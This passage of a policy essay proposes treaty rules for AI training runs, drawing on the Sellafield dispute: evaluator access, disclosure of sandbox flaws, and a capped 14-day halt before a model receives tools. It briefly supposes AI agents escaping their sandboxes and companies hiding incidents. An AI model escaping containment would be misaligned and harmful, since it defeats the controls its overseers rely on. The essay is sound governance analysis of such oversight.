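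A may also be B's competitor. A could learn how far B's companies had got from the size of a run and its test scores, and an attacker could use a description of a sandbox flaw to exploit it. Giving ranges instead of exact figures would reduce the first problem. For the second, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That delay is reasonable for the public, but A's officials should hear at once that a serious flaw exists and get the technical details after the repair. The treaty could also require A to disclose its own large runs on the same terms, which would discourage governments with laboratories of their own from using the process to look for secrets.

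Britain owned BNFL, but B's government may know little more about a private company's training run than the public does. It could then comply with the order by truthfully reporting that it had no information. To prevent this, the order would have to oblige B to use every legal power it has and to report what the company refused to hand over. Some such powers already exist; California, for instance, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If B's report on day 14 recorded a refusal, the judges would have a reason to keep the hold point in place, so the company would have an interest in answering.

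Either side could misuse the talks. B could keep answering questions until the run was over, and A could send 55 new ones every week. A fixed list of questions would prevent most of this, as long as the hold is extended when B fails to answer but not when A asks a question late. B could also claim publicly that the consultations had shown the run was safe. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and evaluators under a court order would need the same right.

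None of this guarantees a result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Ireland's experts eventually visited Sellafield and read its monitoring data, but had no say over what BNFL made there. If A could only read the evaluators' findings, it would be in the same position, and the argument for a halt starts from that weakness.

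### Whether to stop the run at all

A conditional halt would be a compromise between the suspension that Ireland wanted and the consultations it got. The judges would let pre-training go ahead, stop the run before the model received tools, and let it continue once outsiders had tested the sandboxes or 14 days had passed. A would need credible evidence that similar agents had escaped before and that no independent party had recently tested the controls, but it would not have to prove that the finished model was dangerous. The halt would protect A's right to be consulted while consultation could still change what the company did.

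A halt would also give B a reason to answer quickly. In 2001 Britain lost nothing by answering in March instead of December. With a halt in force, each day B delayed its answer would be another day the company could not train.

If chips of this kind rent for $2.50 an hour, which is only an assumption, leaving 100,000 of them idle for 14 days would cost $84 million. The real loss would be smaller if the company used them for other work in the meantime. The lost time might matter more than the money, since companies in other countries would keep training.

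There are objections to a halt besides its cost. The most serious is that an automatic stop after an incident punishes the company that reports it, and so rewards bad logs and silence, when everything else in the order depends on honest records. Evaluators who read the logs themselves reduce the problem, and the judges could impose a longer halt for an incident that the company had hidden, but these measures could not remove the incentive entirely.

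Opponents could also say that a halt is a suspension order under a milder name, and that a state should not get one unless it can show likely harm. They would be right if the halt had no end date. A 14-day halt leaves the company with its checkpoint, staff and customers, and A must produce more evidence than Ireland had. But courts tend to extend temporary measures, and the 2001 order was in force for six and a half years. The halt should therefore expire automatically, and A should have to justify each extension by pointing to something the evaluators had found.

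Governments could also abuse these orders to slow a competitor. Courts in some countries make an applicant for an urgent injunction promise to cover the other side's losses if its claim fails. Ireland never offered to do this, but an AI treaty could copy the rule. A promise to cover the full $84 million would keep a small state out of court even when it had good evidence, so the treaty would need a cap that depended on the applicant's wealth. A rich competitor could still afford to pay, so the evidence requirement would have to be the main safeguard against abuse by that kind of applicant.
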